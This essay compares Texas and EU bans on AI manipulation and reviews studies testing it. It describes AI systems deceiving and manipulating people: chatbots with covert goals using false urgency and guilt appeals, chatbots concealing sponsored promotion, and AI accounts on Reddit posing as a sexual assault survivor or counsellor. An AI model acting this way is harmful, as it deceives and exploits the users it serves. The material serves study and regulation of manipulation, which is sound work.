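The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses manipulation by forbidding anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that anyone did any of these things, or that the system would have caused them to.

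The Texas rule is meant to prevent harm, but the attorney general has to prove intent rather than harm or causation. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to do this by encouraging despair. If users kill themselves and the company could have foreseen it, the company may have broken the European ban. It probably wouldn't have broken the Texas rule, because it intended only to make conversations longer. Under the Texas rule, a company could protect itself by not investigating what its system was doing.

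An intent requirement is easier to enforce against a company that puts its plans in writing. The attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs. If the hotel chain had written "tell them rooms are selling fast, whether or not it's true" in its instructions to the assistant, its intent to deceive would be easy to prove. But Texas's manipulation rule still wouldn't cover the message, because booking a hotel room isn't self-harm, violence or crime.

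The Texas ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies and requires an intent to assign a social score. A private landlord can therefore score tenants by their friendships without breaking it. A welfare agency could argue that it was calculating a fraud risk, not a social score, even if the effect on people was the same. The European ban avoids this argument because it depends on how people are treated as a result of the score, though the authority then has to decide whether that treatment was justified.

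Texas also penalises companies much more lightly. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give a company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for continuing violations. By contrast, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million under Article 5. Giving companies time to fix a problem makes more sense for accidental breaches than for intentional ones, which are the only kind the Texas rule covers.

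### Drafting a ban that works

The justification for a ban doesn't seem to determine how easy it is to enforce. The treaty against human cloning rests largely on dignity, and a laboratory can check whether someone has broken it. A speed limit rests on harm, and police can enforce it with a camera. The European manipulation ban is hard to enforce because the authority must prove that someone's decision changed and that the change had certain consequences. A legislature could put the same requirements in a law based on dignity.

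A ban is easiest to enforce when it describes something an outsider can observe. An authority can see a nude image or a camera that reads employees' faces, but not an impaired capacity to make informed decisions. Where a legislature needs a more abstract term, it can add a concrete example, as the German treaty does with footage of people who are dying or suffering. The example doesn't prevent every dispute, but it makes disputes between regulators and broadcasters more specific.

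The party that has the information should have to produce it. Companies that sell systems for making intimate images already have to produce proof of consent. To enforce a ban on manipulation, the legislature could require companies to keep the messages their systems send and the results of any tests of how well those messages work. The authority could then fine a company just for deleting these records.

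When a rule must depend on an effect, the authority should be able to prove that effect for a group. Consumer law already allows this, since a practice need only be likely to influence an average consumer. The 10,000 customers who received the hotel chain's false message would then provide strong evidence against the chain, whereas 600 separate cases would fail.

A rule for the hotel case could read: "No company may use an AI system to tell customers something false about price, availability or demand, and every company must keep a record of these messages for two years." An inspector would compare the messages with the chain's booking data to see whether rooms were really selling fast, and wouldn't need to know what the guest was thinking. A Kantian could support this rule because it forbids lying to people to get their money, and a harm theorist could support it because such lies often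 leave customers worse off.

But such a precise rule is easy to get around. The chain could stop lying but still wait until the customer was tired, then show her only true messages that were likely to make her anxious. A general ban on manipulation could still cover that, though an authority could rarely prove everything the ban requires. The legislature therefore has reason to keep the general ban for serious cases and add a specific rule whenever companies find a new trick, much as the proposed Digital Fairness Act would do with its blacklist of online designs.

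## How to test an AI system for manipulation under each view

An inspector can enforce a rule against false claims about hotel rooms by comparing a hotel chain's claims with its bookings. Testing a general-purpose chatbot for manipulation before release is harder, because the company doesn't know which tricks the chatbot will use or what its users will be deciding. What the company should measure depends on whether manipulation is banned to protect people's dignity or to prevent harm.

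On the harm view, an evaluator should find out how the system affects people's lives. She randomly assigns some people to talk to it and compares their later beliefs and decisions with those of a control group. The difference is the system's effect, which may not be harmful, since the system may have talked people out of a bad investment. So she also has to find out whether those who changed their minds lost money, health or anything else they valued, which could take months.

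On the dignity view, a tester should read the system's conversations and count how often it deceives people, hides its aim, exploits a weakness or applies false pressure. A failed attempt counts as much as a successful one, so the tester needs no control group. The definitions of these practices must be clear enough for two readers to agree on what qualifies.

The middle view requires evidence about people's judgement, which is harder to observe than a purchase or a lie. An evaluator could ask people whether they noticed the influence, and whether they stand by their decision once they know about it. *DeliberationBench* (2026) instead compares changes in people's opinions after a chat with an AI model to those seen in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue using balanced information. If the changes match, the model may have helped people think. But lies can lead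 people to the same conclusion as a fair discussion, so an evaluator would still have to check for them.

### How far AI systems change opinions and behaviour

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked with a model for about nine minutes and rated it again. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and models told to rely on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

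Giving the models personal information about participants added less than one point. That is mildly reassuring about political advertising, but it has little bearing on the hotel chain, which used its customer's data to choose the hour when she was tired rather than to improve an argument.

Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked with AI models that tried to get them to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. In two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective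 of eight strategies for getting them to sign. A harm theorist who measured only opinions could therefore identify the wrong system as dangerous.

The newest trials compare AI with skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI model by about 21 pence.

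Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

None of these results shows harm. Giving 21 pence to a children's charity doesn't harm the giver, and someone who changes her mind about housing policy may be right to do so. Ethics rules stop researchers from seriously harming people for an experiment, so researchers can measure influence directly but usually have to infer harm. Researchers also pay participants to sit through a conversation that many people would abandon at home.

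An experiment by Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the researchers hadn't told the chatbots which tactics to use.

### Google DeepMind's test of both process and outcome

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured technique and effect separately. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants had to form a view on a public policy, divide money between two investment funds or choose between two food supplements. The researchers invented the funds and supplements, which limited the potential harm to participants.

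About a third of the participants read cards that favoured one option. The others talked to the model, which had a covert goal of promoting one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other half, they suggested no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone.

An AI judge measured process harm by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it didn't.

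As a stand-in for outcome harm, the researchers measured changes in beliefs and behaviour. The results varied by subject:

- *Public policy*: the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference.
- *Investment*: the instruction made people more likely to strengthen a view they already held. It didn't make them significantly more likely to reverse their view or to stake their own bonus on it.
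- *Health*: people were more likely to reverse their preference when the model had instructions to manipulate. Without them, it was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

More than tripling the rate of manipulative replies often made no detectable difference to what people did. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned others. The appeals to fear and guilt may have backfired, but these are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

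The design has two weaknesses, one for each view. A harm theorist would want a control group that talked to an honest chatbot. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with AI was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message, so Gemini might have beaten the cards without any manipulation. A dignity theorist would say that 8.8 per cent is far too low, because the model hid its goal in every conversation and the eight tactics the judge looked for didn't include hiding a goal.

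### An experiment close to the hotel case

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 American readers choose an e-book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Without telling the readers, they picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". With an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 per cent of readers chose one. With a chatbot told to promote those books, 61.2 per cent did.

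The readers could then keep the book or take $1 instead. Roughly a third kept the book, with no statistically significant difference between the groups. By this measure, the chatbot's customers were no worse off than people who used the search engine. Like the hotel guest, they ended up with something about as good as what they would otherwise have chosen.

A harm theorist would find little to object to here, unless the chatbot also made people pay more. But once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who wanted to keep their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted the sponsored books. With the search engine, it fell by about one point, which could be chance. On the middle view, the larger drop is evidence that the chatbot had interfered with some people's judgement. But that drop is fairly small, and a reader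 could give up a good book just because she was annoyed.

The researchers also told some chatbots to conceal that they were promoting anything. Only 14.6 per cent of the readers who used these chatbots noticed any bias, compared with 22.3 per cent when the chatbot had no such instruction. But concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, and only 40.7 per cent chose a sponsored book. A dignity theorist would consider the concealing chatbot worse than the other, while a harm theorist who counted changed decisions would consider it better.

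Disclosure didn't help much either. Another group received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, and 55.5 per cent still chose a sponsored book, which wasn't significantly below 61.2 per cent. The labels disclosed the seller's interest, but the chatbot kept criticising the other books. Disclosure therefore satisfies only part of the dignity view, because a reader can know that someone is paying for the advice without knowing how it misleads her.

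### Whether manipulation makes a system more persuasive

On present evidence, more persuasive AI systems don't reliably use more manipulative techniques. The best predictor of persuasion is how many factual claims a system makes. In the trials against debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. When they limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

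Deliberate fabrication doesn't seem to make a model much more persuasive. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information. It made more inaccurate claims than a model told to use real evidence, but it was no more persuasive.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. In a study of 120 people, stronger appeals to authority, urgency and popularity were associated with higher scores on an index of "behavioral vulnerability". This evidence is weak because the sample is small and the paper gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, for what appears to be the same relationship. The index also includes people's emotional reactions, so an upsetting message could raise the score without changing anyone's decision.

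Deliberate lies added little to persuasiveness, but the most persuasive systems in the 2025 experiments did make more false claims. When the researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups, against 16 per cent on average. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims. These systems may do quite well if a dignity theorist counts only deception that a company designed, but they do badly if every false statement counts.

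Testers can't rely on users to notice false claims. In the trials against debaters, the share of false claims a speaker made had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the speaker had made things up. A company that waited for complaints would therefore miss most of the problem.

Making many claims quickly might itself be manipulative, even if every claim is true. The AI models sent replies of about 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. That speed and volume leave a listener little time to think of objections. But if people had merely been overwhelmed, one might expect the AI's effects to fade faster than those of human persuaders, and they didn't.

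*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models are more successful at persuading people. *CogManip* (2026) had an AI judge score 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies across 1,000 scenarios. The most capable models mostly scored highest, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, which suggests that developers can train a capable model to manipulate less. A single score is hard to interpret because *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that a model's rank on one task didn't carry over to others.

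So far, these experiments give little support to the idea that a harm theorist could use manipulative tactics as an early warning of harm. A system can have little effect despite using many tactics, or change many minds with only a few, so an evaluator who cares about both tactics and effects has to measure both.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used AI accounts to measure persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The users didn't know they were taking part. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), AI models wrote 16 replies to each post, and an AI judge chose which one to publish. To personalise some replies, the researchers had models guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.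 The accounts also used invented identities. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, these included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the researchers wrote in their draft that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones.

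Nobody showed that any user was worse off. A delta means someone changed their mind, and some of the new opinions may have been better. A harm theorist could still worry about people who confided in an invented survivor, or about regular users who no longer trusted each other, but the researchers didn't measure either. Their defence also fitted the harm view: "We believe the benefits outweigh the risks," as quoted in The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

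The Reddit forum's moderators called the experiment with AI-generated comments "psychological manipulation". In Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they say that people don't come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon". Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The people who objected mostly didn't argue about the size of the risks, and these complaints would be just as strong if the AI accounts hadn't earned any deltas, which users award to comments that change their views.

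A spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* that a university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance (Ho, 2025). The university stood by its approval but said that the lead researcher had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers decided not to publish their results.

Jaidka and Ahmed later ran roughly the test a dignity theorist would recommend. They used an AI model to label the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release, and found that 42.9 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a survivor or a counsellor. A language model wrote the comments, so these claims were false whether or not they persuaded anyone. The analysis needed no control group and put nobody at risk.

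The dignity view also limits how researchers may run a test. Salvi and colleagues deceived their readers as well, but those readers had agreed in advance to studies involving deception, and they learned the truth at the end. But people who know they are in a study may be more careful than they would be at home, so a dignity theorist has to accept less realistic evidence.

### Three systems compared

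Suppose that three AI systems each talk to 100 people:

- *System A* sells a savings plan with open, accurate arguments and changes ten decisions.
- *System B* sells the same plan. It falsely tells 40 people that the offer ends tonight, and it changes two decisions.
- *System C* tells the same lie to 40 smokers about a free course for giving up smoking, and two of them quit as a result.

The savings plan turns out badly, and everyone who bought it because of A or B loses €200.

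A harm theorist who just adds up the losses would rank A worst, because its customers lost €2,000 and B's lost €400, and C best, because it may have saved two lives. But on Feinberg's definition of harm, which requires a wrong as well as a loss, only B harmed anyone, because A's customers knew what they were buying.

A dignity theorist ranks A first, however the plan performed, and B and C equally last, because both lied to 40 people. C's good purpose doesn't excuse the lie, though it might if the smokers had asked for that kind of pressure. On the middle view, C also does process harm, but the benefit of quitting can outweigh it, so C ranks above B. Someone who gives enough weight to the smokers' health might even rank C above A.

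Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act would probably allow all three. A uses no prohibited technique. B does, but two people losing €200 each is unlikely to count as significant harm. C resembles the stop-smoking chatbot that the European Commission considers lawful. If B's customers had lost their life savings, the ban could cover B but still not A.

| View | Ranking, best first | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
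| Harm, adding up all losses | C, B, A | Money lost and health gained |
| Harm, on Feinberg's definition | C, A, B | Losses that also wrong someone |
| Dignity | A, then B and C equally | Number of people deceived |
| Middle view | A, C, B | Deception, weighed against benefits |
| Article 5(1)(a) | All three probably lawful | Technique and significant harm |

The harm rankings depend on how the savings plan performs, which an evaluator can't know when she tests the systems. If the plan had earned each buyer €200, A would have done more good than B and B's lie would have cost nobody anything, but the dignity ranking would be the same.

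The systems also differ in how easily she would catch them. Suppose 20 in 100 people would have bought the plan anyway. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual level of statistical significance, she would need about 290 people in each group for A and about 6,500 for B. But if she read ten randomly chosen conversations from B, the chance of missing every lie would be less than 1 per cent. So even a harm theorist has a practical reason to count lies before release.

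### What companies and the EU code measure

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. EPD (2025), a network that supports democracy, cites a definition of this risk as a model helping someone deliberately distort what whole populations or important decision-makers believe or do, using means such as persuasion, deception and messages tailored to individuals.

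Akbulut and colleagues say that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That seems broadly right. The definition mentions both deception and persuasion, and either becomes a risk because of the number or importance of the people affected. The code therefore mostly reflects the harm view, applied to whole societies, and wouldn't cover a chatbot that lied to a few hundred hotel guests.

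Under the code, tests should also reflect how a model behaves in real use. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports discussions about how developers should build realistic scenarios for chatbots, other companies' apps and AI agents. Realistic tests matter under both views because a model that is honest in a plain chat window may behave differently once a retailer has told it to sell something.

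Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, has included harmful manipulation since September 2025. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm. This policy takes the harm view, with a very high threshold. The company's research is broader than its policy. When it released Gemini 3 Pro, it published results on how far the model changed people's beliefs and behaviour. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues added figures on how often the model used manipulative tactics.

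In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. The Model Spec forbids a model to steer users to pursue its own agenda, whether or not this causes harm. OpenAI therefore applies something like the harm view when deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, and something closer to the dignity view to everyday conversations.

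Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, have included scores for how often a model deceives or flatters users in simulated conversations. These scores fit the dignity view because they describe the model's conduct. But tests with simulated users can't show whether real people would have believed the model or acted on what it said.

System B would fall below the thresholds in the EU code and in both companies' frameworks for severe risks. It lies to 40 of every 100 people but costs only two of them €200 each. Counting the false claims in its conversations would reveal the lying, and the developer would then have to decide how many are too many.
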